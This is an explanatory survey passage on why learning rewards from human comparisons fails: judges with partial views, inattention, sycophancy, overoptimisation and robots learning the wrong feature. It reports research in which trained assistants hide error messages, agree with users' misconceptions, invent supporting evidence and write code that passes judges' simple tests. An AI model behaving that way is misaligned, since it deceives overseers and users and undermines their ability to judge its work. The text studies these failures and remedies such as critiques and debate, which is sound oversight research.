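A judge who misunderstands what happened will give a misleading answer, however the question is asked. In an early experiment with comparisons, a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so that the hand only appeared to hold the ball. Lang and colleagues point out that the judges saw the scene from one angle and couldn't tell the trick from a real grasp. OpenAI's own account, *Learning from human preferences*, reports that the developers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

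The judges were not careless, and the reward model fitted their answers correctly. The repair worked because someone noticed the trick and found a cue that exposed it. Developers can't count on doing either when the output is a long program, or when an assistant does most of its work where judges can't see it. For example, people who use ChatGPT with web access can rate an answer without having seen the pages it relies on.

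### Looking good to a judge with a partial view

The earlier result that comparisons determine the return of every trajectory assumes judges who see everything. Lang and colleagues extend the Boltzmann model to judges who don't. Such a judge sees an observation o, such as a log file or a video from one angle, which several trajectories could have produced. The judge has a belief B(τ | o) about which trajectory it was, and values the observation at the average return under that belief:

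v(o) = Σ B(τ | o) r(τ).

A judge prefers observation o to o′ with probability σ(β(v(o) − v(o′))), where v is the apparent return, meaning the return the judge believes the trajectory earned. Ordinary RLHF does not account for this belief. If a given trajectory always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns v instead of the true return r, and then trains a policy to maximise v.

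A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return v exceeds its true return r, and its underestimation error is the amount by which r exceeds v. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to the policy with the highest true return.

- Deceptive inflation: the trained policy has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy, and it looks better.
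- Overjustification: the trained policy has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy, but its true return is lower.

Deceptive inflation requires only that training favours behaviour that gives judges false beliefs, even if there is no intention to deceive. Overjustification is like a doctoral student spending the whole weekly meeting on the details of last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

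If RLHF selects a policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, at least one of these failures must have occurred. For any policy,

average apparent return = average true return + average overestimation − average underestimation.

If a policy scores higher than the best policy on the left side of the equation but has a lower true return, judges must overestimate its return more than they do the best policy's (deceptive inflation) or underestimate it less (overjustification). The result also covers DPO.

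In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has installed graphics drivers and can now try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The return is 11 for a successful installation, 1 for stopping after the drivers, −4 for a failure with an error message, and −5 for a failure with the message suppressed. The judge sees only a log. If the log mentions only the drivers, the assistant could have stopped there or hidden a failure. A judge who thinks these equally likely would give the log an apparent return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. That is higher than the −4 for a visible failure, so a failed installation looks better to the judge when the assistant hides the error.

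The table gives average returns for a moderately suspicious judge and for a very suspicious judge in a case where the installation rarely works.

| What the assistant does after the drivers | True return, 50% success | Apparent return, 50% suspicion | True return, 10% success | Apparent return, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |
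| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |

In the first case, RLHF selects a policy that hides errors, which is called deceptive inflation. Honest logging would look better only if the judge suspected a hidden failure with a probability above 5/6. But more suspicion isn't a general remedy, because in the second case the judge is that suspicious and RLHF selects another bad policy. The best choice is to stop, but stopping looks like a cover-up, so the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail, with full logging, to show that it has hidden nothing. This is called overjustification.

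### Modelling what the judge sees

If the learner has the judge's belief for each observation, it can fit returns that explain the judgements under that belief, instead of treating v as the true return. Whether this determines the true return depends on which trajectories look alike to the judge.

In another of the paper's examples, an assistant has installed Python and can add NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful installation of NumPy leaves no message, so a log that mentions only Python could mean that the assistant installed NumPy or that it skipped it. The assistant can also print a long report, which the judge dislikes. The best policy is to install NumPy without printing the report, but ordinary RLHF leads the assistant to skip NumPy if the judge is trusting and to print the report if the judge is sceptical.

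Here the learner can work out the return of skipping NumPy from trajectories that the judge can identify from the log. Since the reward depends only on the situations visited, the return of installing Python alone is

(Python, then a failed NumPy) − (a failed NumPy without Python) + (doing nothing).

The learner then needs to work out only the return of a quiet success. Suppose the judge is 90% sure that a log mentioning only Python means success, and values that log 4.5 more than Python alone. A quiet success must be worth 5 more than Python alone, because 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

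The CUDA example has no such solution. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have suppressed an error. If the judge considers both cases equally likely, comparisons determine only the average of the two returns. Both true returns are 11, but returns of 1 for success with normal logging and 21 for success with errors suppressed would fit the comparisons equally well. With a 50% chance of success, those alternative returns would average 8 for suppressing errors and −1.5 for normal logging. A learner with a perfect model of the judge could therefore still train an assistant that hides errors.

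Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations, two for each example. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four. A learner that took the judge's belief into account found the best policy in three, but still hid errors in the CUDA case with 50% suspicion. The researchers attribute its success in the other CUDA case to luck, since the theory predicts ambiguity there too. They also knew the simulated judge's beliefs exactly, which is never possible with real judges. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the return, but two judges may have quite different beliefs about the same log. People also don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, so the researchers suggest modelling only what judges expect about the features that affect the reward.

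A more direct remedy is to show some judges everything. Full views are harder to provide than partial ones, but developers could combine a few full views with many partial ones. They could also let judges ask the policy about what it did, although nobody yet knows how to ensure that its answers reflect what it has represented about the situation.

### Failing to notice

A judge who can see everything may still miss a serious error. Suppose two answers about a medicine are equally fluent, but one misplaces a decimal point. Most judges with only a minute to compare them might choose almost at random. A reward model trained on these choices would then give both answers about the same score, despite the seriousness of the error.

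Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting β vary between comparisons. If Δ is the difference in reward that a judge would see after careful thought, the log odds of choosing A over B are

d + βΔ.

When β is low, the difference Δ has little effect on the judge's choice. The default d covers everything that sways the choice independently of Δ, such as a habit of picking the first answer or the longer one. The formula draws on an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of gathering information, so β falls as information takes more effort to gather. The theory leads to exactly this formula only under special conditions, so using it for judges is still an assumption.

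Several explanations then fit the same data. If 55% of judges choose A, the log odds of that choice are about 0.2, and each row of the following table is consistent with that value.

| Explanation | β | Δ | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are nearly equally good | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A is much better, but few judges notice | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |
| A is much worse, but it is longer and few judges notice | 0.05 | −4 | 0.4 |

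More judgements of the same kind only measure the 0.2 more precisely. Xing proves that for any set of comparison probabilities and any proposed rewards, some choice of defaults makes the rewards consistent with the probabilities. A larger reward model doesn't help, because the labels don't contain the information needed to tell which rewards are right.

When judges are less attentive, the learner needs more judgements, even if it knows β and there is no default. To decide which of two answers is better with at most a 5% chance of error, it needs at least about 81 independent judgements if βΔ is 0.2, and about 324 if attention falls by half. A program that only chooses which pairs to ask about can't avoid needing these extra judgements, unless judges attend more closely to the pairs it chooses.

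Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when a majority of judges picks the better answer in each pair. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Judges choose A over B 52.5% of the time, A over C 52.5%, and B over C 62.2%, because C's faults are obvious only next to B. If all pairs are equally common, fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives B a score of about 0.33, A 0.27 and C 0. B ranks first because it wins the largest share of its comparisons, as with the Borda count in the previous section. Here, though, the judges agree on what is good and differ only in what they notice.

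If one reward function explained every choice, the log odds around a loop would sum to zero, because each option's reward would be added once and subtracted once. In the example, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.1, 0.5 and −0.1, which sum to 0.5, so no single reward function explains these data.

Xing applied a statistical version of this test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The loops have little effect on predictions, however, and counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the evidence (p = 0.06). The votes also combine many people and prompts,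 so disagreement could have created the loops even if every voter was attentive.

Separating reward from attention requires data about how people judge. Xing looked at an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the right answers, so they could measure each person's sensitivity directly. Sensitivity varied sixfold. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People averaged 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences.

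An extra second looking at one bar was also associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step of real difference. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

Comparing two bars is much simpler than comparing two essays, and a quick answer about an essay could mean that the choice was easy or that the judge didn't read it. Response times would therefore be most useful alongside other checks. Showing some pairs in both orders would reveal a preference for the first position. Giving judges more time on a random sample would show which near-ties turn into clear preferences. Planting errors in a few pairs would measure how often judges notice them.

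### Flattery and persuasion

Real preference data show that judges can err by favouring responses that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset published by Anthropic. They used a language model to label how the two responses in each pair differed, for example in truthfulness, confidence or agreement with the user's views, and estimated how each property affected the judges' choices. Agreement with the user was one of the best predictors of which response won. Judges also favoured truthfulness, which conflicts with agreement when the user is wrong.

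The researchers then tested that conflict with common misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 gave a well-written response endorsing the misconception a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. It did better when the correction included a helpful explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false response higher about 45% of the time. Human judges also sometimes chose convincing false responses over correct ones. They can check such claims only as far as they know the facts or take the time to look them up.

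In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its widely used GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This account is the developer's reconstruction rather than the result of a controlled experiment, but it fits what Sharma and colleagues had found in the data.

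In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes models harder to judge, which a biased dataset alone does not establish. People judged a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems, before and after RLHF. They had three to ten minutes for each, and the researchers knew which outputs were correct. After RLHF, people approved more of the outputs, although the model had not become better at the tasks.

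| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about long texts | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

A person's approval was therefore weaker evidence after training. If half the answers to the reading questions were correct and judges accepted 80% of the correct ones, an accepted answer would be correct 66% of the time before RLHF and 55% after it. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the judges' simple tests but were harder to read. Lang and colleagues cite the study as evidence of behaviour that matches deceptive inflation. The models were small by current standards and the judges were short of time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. However, the models learned to mislead from an ordinary reward for approval, without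 anyone training them to do so.

### Critiques, smaller questions and debate

If judges miss errors because finding them takes too much effort, a machine assistant could do some of the searching. Xing expresses the aim as raising β on the comparisons that matter. The assistant can also change the default d, for example by making every answer it criticises look bad. A useful test therefore has to measure whether judges become more accurate, since assistance could also just make them more confident.

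A model-written critique points out possible faults in an output, and a person decides whether they are real and how much they matter. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues found that people who saw such critiques noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries. Models could sometimes detect a bad answer but not describe what was wrong with it, so their critiques were incomplete.

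Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to programming in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. On code with naturally occurring errors, judges preferred a trained model's critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases, and the model found more bugs. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a judge to reject good code. People working with the model found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones, so they mainly filtered out false alarms. A person can check a fault that the critique points out, but the critique doesn't help them find one that it omits.

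Recursive reward modelling applies such assistance repeatedly. Jan Leike and colleagues (2018), who proposed it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, use the example of a system that writes a novel. Reading every draft would take a judge far too long, so other systems summarise the plot, check the grammar and comment on the characters. People train these helpers by the same method, assuming that a plot summary is easier to judge than a novel. The human still makes the final comparison, using the helpers' reports.

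The proposal included no experiments. A related project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), trained a model to summarise short passages and then summarise the summaries, so people could judge each step without reading the whole book. About 5% of the final summaries matched the quality of those written by people who had read the book. When the work is split this way, a detail that a lower level leaves out can't reach the levels above. If each level keeps an important fact 95% of the time, three levels keep it about 86% of the time. Errors in a helper's training could accumulate in the same way.

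In debate, two systems argue for different answers and look for errors in each other's arguments, and a person decides which made the better case. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that a false claim would be easier to expose than to defend, so the judge wouldn't need to find the flaw alone. They tested it with an image classifier as the judge, which saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier's accuracy was 88.9% when two debating programs took turns revealing the pixels, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

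Results with human judges are mixed. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about stories that only the debating models could read. The judges answered 60% of the questions correctly without help and 88% with debate. The debaters could support their claims with quotations, which a program checked against the story. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) had earlier given people one written argument for each of two answers to a difficult reading question, but the arguments didn't improve their accuracy.

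Checked quotations may explain part of the difference, since they give the judge some facts that neither debater can invent. But few practical questions come with a text that settles the answer, and debate does not protect against an error that both debaters make. A judge who responds more to confidence than to evidence could also choose the better speaker, even when that debater is wrong.

### Vision-language models as judges of robots

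Critiques and debate leave the verdict to a person, but some robotics researchers now have a model make the comparisons. In *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a person only writes the goal, such as folding a cloth diagonally. The robot's policy acts in a simulator, and a program picks random pairs of images from its attempts. A vision-language model first describes how well each image meets the goal, then picks the better one or reports no clear difference. These choices are used to train a reward model, as in ordinary preference learning.

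Wang and colleagues ask for comparisons because numerical scores from such models are noisy and inconsistent. They also assume that the images reveal whether the robot has succeeded. This assumption fails for the robot hand that only appeared to grasp the ball, and a model that sees the same image as the human judge has no more information about depth.

Label quality depends on the images and on how different they look. In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) compared a vision-language model's choices with actual progress in ten simulated tasks. Given short videos, the model chose correctly 51.5% of the time, chose incorrectly 15.0% of the time, and gave no preference 33.5% of the time, so it was right in about 77% of the cases where it made a choice. With single images, the figures were 41.6% correct, 15.6% incorrect and 42.8% no preference.

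Policies trained partly on these labels nevertheless succeeded in 99.0% of attempts across seven tasks, close to the 99.3% achieved with the benchmark's own detailed reward. One reason is that Ni and colleagues combined two rewards. The first was a program, chosen from several written by a language model because it agreed best with the video comparisons. The second came from a reward model trained on the same comparisons. The comparisons also covered how the robot did a task. In a hammering task, selecting a program only by whether the nail went in could lead the robot to strike it with the hammer's handle, and the comparisons helped prevent this.

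Another reason is that random errors do limited damage. If a judge picks the wrong clip 23% of the time regardless of what the clips contain, the better clip still wins most comparisons, though the learned rewards end up closer together. But errors that always favour the same kind of behaviour don't average out, and more labels only increase the reward model's confidence in them. Ni and colleagues warn that biases in the models could carry over into the rewards and policies.

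Their experiments also excluded the kind of error described in the grasping example. To help the image-based reward models, the researchers pointed the camera at the objects and made the simulated robot arm transparent, which kept it from blocking the view. The results therefore don't show how often a model would mistake an obstructed view for success. The policies drove in a nail with a real robot arm in 16 of 20 attempts, but the researchers had trained them in simulation.

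The judge's mistakes can also depend on the prompt. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from Wang and colleagues' prompt and found that the models often favoured whichever clip came second and attributed details of one image to the other. Having the model describe each clip separately before comparing them largely removed both faults. The researchers then measured how well five vision-language models could tell which of two frames came later in a successful demonstration.

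| Frames apart | No answer | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

The models were reliable when the frames looked clearly different, and usually abstained when they didn't. The averages cover four tasks in the first three rows, three in the fourth and two in the last. More importantly, every frame came from a successful demonstration, so a later frame was better than an earlier one. The test contains no failures that look like success, where a confident wrong answer would do the most harm.

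Wu and colleagues used this pattern to save queries. Their program estimates the probability that the model will answer, multiplies it by the expected information, and asks about the pairs with the highest scores. When opening a drawer, the robot reached a 30% success rate after 960 queries, compared with 1,640 for Wang and colleagues' method. The share of queries without an answer fell from 55.5% to 29.6%. Across six tasks, the complete system succeeded in 88.9% of attempts and the older method in 65.1%.

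This way of saving queries has a drawback for oversight. A real grasp and a feigned one may look almost identical, so the program would tend to avoid comparing them. In Xing's terms, it can't tell pairs that are close in quality from pairs whose difference is hidden. Someone looking for hidden failures would need to examine some of the skipped pairs from a better view.

The system also learned three tasks on a real robot, using 500 to 720 comparisons for each. People reset the objects after each attempt. The arm sometimes pushed dangerously hard against a handle, and the image comparisons didn't adequately prevent this, so the researchers restricted where the arm could move and added a small penalty for movements that an obstacle had blocked. Force is hard to see in a still image, so people had to recognise the danger and write that part of the reward themselves.

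Both studies measured progress towards a goal, and neither compared the models' labels with people's preferences. Progress is a reasonable standard for opening a drawer, but it doesn't cover how a person would like a robot to behave around them. Developers who use automatic labels could have people check a random sample, with extra camera angles or force measurements. If 10% of the preferred clips contained a trick that a person would recognise with this extra information, people checking 50 of those clips at random would miss it about 0.5% of the time. If only 1% contained the trick, they would miss it about 60% of the time.

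## What happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward?

Even if judges see everything, make no mistakes and agree with one another, a reward model fitted to their comparisons will be wrong about some outputs, because it has learned from a limited sample. Training a policy on that model tends to make those outputs more common. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a policy that drifts away from the fine-tuned model and exploits weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. Training that raises the learned reward while true quality falls is called overoptimisation.

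### How a rare error becomes a common one

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the policy's summaries contains an invented quotation, and that the reward model wrongly scores these above all others but ranks the rest as the judges would. About 0.2% of random pairs contain exactly one such summary, so the reward model's rankings match the judges' on 99.8% of pairs. The chance that best-of-n picks a summary with an invented quotation is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

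| Responses per prompt, n | Chance of picking an invented quotation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same effect. Suppose the bad summaries score 1 point higher than the others, which all score the same. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a bad summary by exp(1/λ), so bad summaries make up 0.3% of its output with λ = 1, 13% with λ = 0.2 and 96% with λ = 0.1.

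Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. The error is how wrong the reward model is on average over its data, and the regret is how far the trained policy's return falls short of the best possible. A short argument connects the two. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the learned one, π* the best policy and π̂ the policy that is best under r̂. Writing r(π) for the average reward of a policy, we have

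r(π*) − r(π̂) = [r(π*) − r̂(π*)] + [r̂(π*) − r̂(π̂)] + [r̂(π̂) − r(π̂)].

The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ is best under r̂. If the average error on the data is ε, and neither policy produces any output more than C times as often as it occurs in the data, each of the other brackets is at most Cε. The regret is therefore at most 2Cε.

If every output has a probability of at least q in the data, C is at most 1/q, so a small enough error guarantees low regret. But if q = 0.001, this argument guarantees regret below 0.1 only when the average error is below 0.00005, and most of a language model's possible responses are far rarer than 1 in 1,000. Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed error there are realistic data distributions under which the regret can be high. They find similar problems when training includes a penalty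 for leaving the reference policy.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of a great many outputs, which would be expensive to get from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. In each pair of responses, the one this model scored higher was labelled as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one. The policies were versions of GPT-3 that had already learned from human demonstrations.

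The true score, meaning the large model's score, rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

R is the gain in true score over the initial policy. The coefficients a and b depend on the method, the reward model's size and the amount of data. With a larger b, the true score starts falling sooner.

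For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5 and the gain is 1.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching this peak takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. The gain returns to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion responses, so best-of-n is unlikely to become worse than the initial policy in this example, though it can easily waste effort past the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The two methods' distances aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence for the same improvement.

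Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure because its slope is infinite at d = 0, which they say is probably wrong.

Larger reward models had a smaller b. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty raised the learned score at a given divergence without measurably raising the true score, so in this experiment it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

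One prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the small reward model picked "A sponge". With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the small model scored at 0.90 and the large model at −0.34. By n = 30,000, it had switched to an answer about potholes. The large model scored that answer at 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave the sponge, so the large model is itself a doubtful standard of truth. The curves describe the gap between the two reward models and leave out any gap between the labels and what people want, including the effects of misled judges.

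### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the problem also arises with DPO, which doesn't train a separate reward model. They also tested identity preference optimisation and a similar method called SLiC. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of λ each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

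All three methods produced the same rise and fall. With a weak KL constraint, the policies often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model (1 billion parameters) deteriorated almost immediately. Identity preference optimisation was the least affected and showed little or no decline with the largest model (6.9 billion parameters). Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so these results don't establish the curve's exact shape.

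Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to the problem noted earlier, that DPO can move probability to responses that nobody compared. In their example, there are three possible responses, and the dataset contains two judgements, one for the first response over the second and one for the second over the first. If the reference policy makes these two responses equally likely, any policy that also makes them equally likely minimises DPO's loss, whether it gives them 50% each or gives them 0.5% each and the third response 99%.

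The training statistics were of little use as a warning. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of a policy's implicit reward in predicting preferences had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries. Identity preference optimisation showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

### When does a KL penalty protect against error?

Reward errors alone don't explain why the true score falls. Suppose the quality of the reference policy's responses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an error with the same distribution, independent of quality. A policy trained on this reward gains half a point of quality for every point of learned reward, because selecting for high scores selects equally for quality and error. The learned reward overstates the improvement, but true quality never falls, however weak the penalty.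 Gao and colleagues conclude from this that their curves must have another cause, either errors with a different distribution or errors that depend on what the response is like.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome depends on how the errors in the learned reward are distributed. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high learned reward while their true quality is no better than the reference policy's.

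The difference comes from how much KL divergence the policy needs to reach an extreme error. With normal errors, raising the average error by m points takes a divergence of at least m²/2, so raising it by 2 points takes at least 2. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above t is 1/t². The reference policy then makes an error above 1,000 once in a million responses, and such errors average 2,000. A policy that makes them once in a thousand responses gains about 2 points of learned reward at a divergence of only 0.006. If it instead raises the frequency of errors above a million from once in 10¹² responses to once in a million, it again gains about 2 points, at a divergence of 0.000013. The policy can therefore gain any amount of learned reward with almost no divergence, while nearly all its responses stay the same. No value of λ prevents this, because the sum Z(x) in the formula for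 the optimal policy is infinite for every λ.

A real reward model has a highest possible score, so the infinite case is an idealisation, but a model with a few enormous scores could behave similarly. Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring text to measure the tails of existing reward models, and their results were consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed error, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in practice.

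If today's reward models have light tails, the fall in the true score probably comes from errors that depend on the response. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to reward models scoring outputs unlike those they were trained on. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. The policy then writes ever longer answers, even past the length at which they stop improving.

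### How far do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the learner has no information about the others, so at best it can find the highest of about 2M draws. The policy is also limited by its KL budget K. The largest possible gain is

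σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and unlimited K, raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts this limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. That is 500 times as much data for 37% more improvement. The useful KL budget also grows slowly, by about 4.6 for every hundredfold increase in comparisons.

In this theory, increasing the budget beyond log(1 + 2pM) neither helps nor harms. The learned reward in the proof is the exact average quality of each response given the comparisons, so a response that nobody compared gets an average score and optimisation does not push the policy towards it. A larger budget can do harm when the learned reward is a neural network that scores such responses too highly.

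To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. They measured the best true score each trained model could reach when choosing among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. This peak score grew in line with √log M, which explained 97–99% of its variation when the labels had no noise. The pattern held when noise reversed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse.

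Slow growth is better established than its exact form. For the smallest model, log M fitted almost as well as √log M (99.0% against 99.2%), although the square root fitted better for the larger models. The experiments also used no human judgements. They simulated KL-penalised training by reweighting responses from the reference policy instead of training a policy, so they can't show what happens when a policy learns to write something the reference policy would practically never write.

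### Robots that learn the wrong feature

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found large failures in simulated robots even with plentiful, error-free comparisons. For each task, a program used the true reward to label 52,326 comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model to these labels and trained a policy on that model.

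| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failing policies scored higher than the successful ones under the learned rewards, so poor reinforcement learning can't explain these results. Under the learned reward for the feeding task, for instance, the policy trained on that reward scored 277 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 124.

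The reward learned for the feeding robot favoured moving the spoon in one direction rather than bringing it closer to the mouth. In nearly all the training data, the spoon approached from in front of the patient's face. If x is how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, the rewards −x and −|x| agree on all such movements, so comparisons between them fit both rewards equally well. But 20 centimetres behind the mouth, −|x| is −20 and −x is +20. The learned reward was close to −x, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The reward learned for the reaching robot slightly favoured fast joint movement, because speed and success happened to be correlated in its data, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

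Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. This didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the robot needs for the task. Hiding relevant inputs was worse. In one test, the robot succeeded 4% of the time with a reward model that couldn't detect the food, against 97% with one that could, because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Learned rewards worked better for a simulated running robot, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With at least 7,140 preference comparisons, its learned reward was roughly right.

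People could help by explaining their choices. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, attach a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and a second network turns each trajectory into a vector φ(τ). The method splits the trajectory's vector into a part along the reason and a remainder:

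φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward is the dot product of φ with a vector for the task description, so it also splits into two parts, one from the component of φ along the reason and one from the remainder. In one version, training fits the comparisons using only the first part, and penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the second. If colour ends up in the remainder, training can no longer use it to explain why the person preferred one trajectory.

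Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for the picking task and always blue for the placing task. They then swapped the colours. An ordinary reward model for picking predicted 54% of the new comparisons correctly, and one trained on both tasks without reasons predicted 60%. With reasons, accuracy was 82%, or 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had one. The effect was larger with camera images. The ordinary model was right 17% of the time, worse than guessing, because it had relied on colour. Models trained with reasons were right 71% of the time with two tasks and 96% with four.

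Reasons didn't help on every task. On pulling, one of the four tasks in the version without images, the model with reasons scored 86% and the model without them scored 91%. A program wrote all the reasons, and they were always correct. But people don't always know why they prefer something, and a wrong reason would push the reward towards the wrong feature.

### Remedies during training

The KL penalty, the standard safeguard, gave no measurable benefit beyond early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Tien and colleagues found that a related penalty made matters worse. They trained a discriminator to recognise behaviour unlike the reward model's training data and penalised the policy for such behaviour, but the policy learned to exploit the discriminator too.

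Fresh comparisons of the policy's current outputs attack the cause, and Gao and colleagues calculate the effect on their curve for reinforcement learning. If developers collect new comparisons k times at equal distances, and each round starts with the same a and b, the gain becomes

d(a − b log d + b log k).

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. This is only a prediction, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail for large k because the curve doesn't hold at very short distances. Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models failed on Atari games, which at least supports the direction of the effect.

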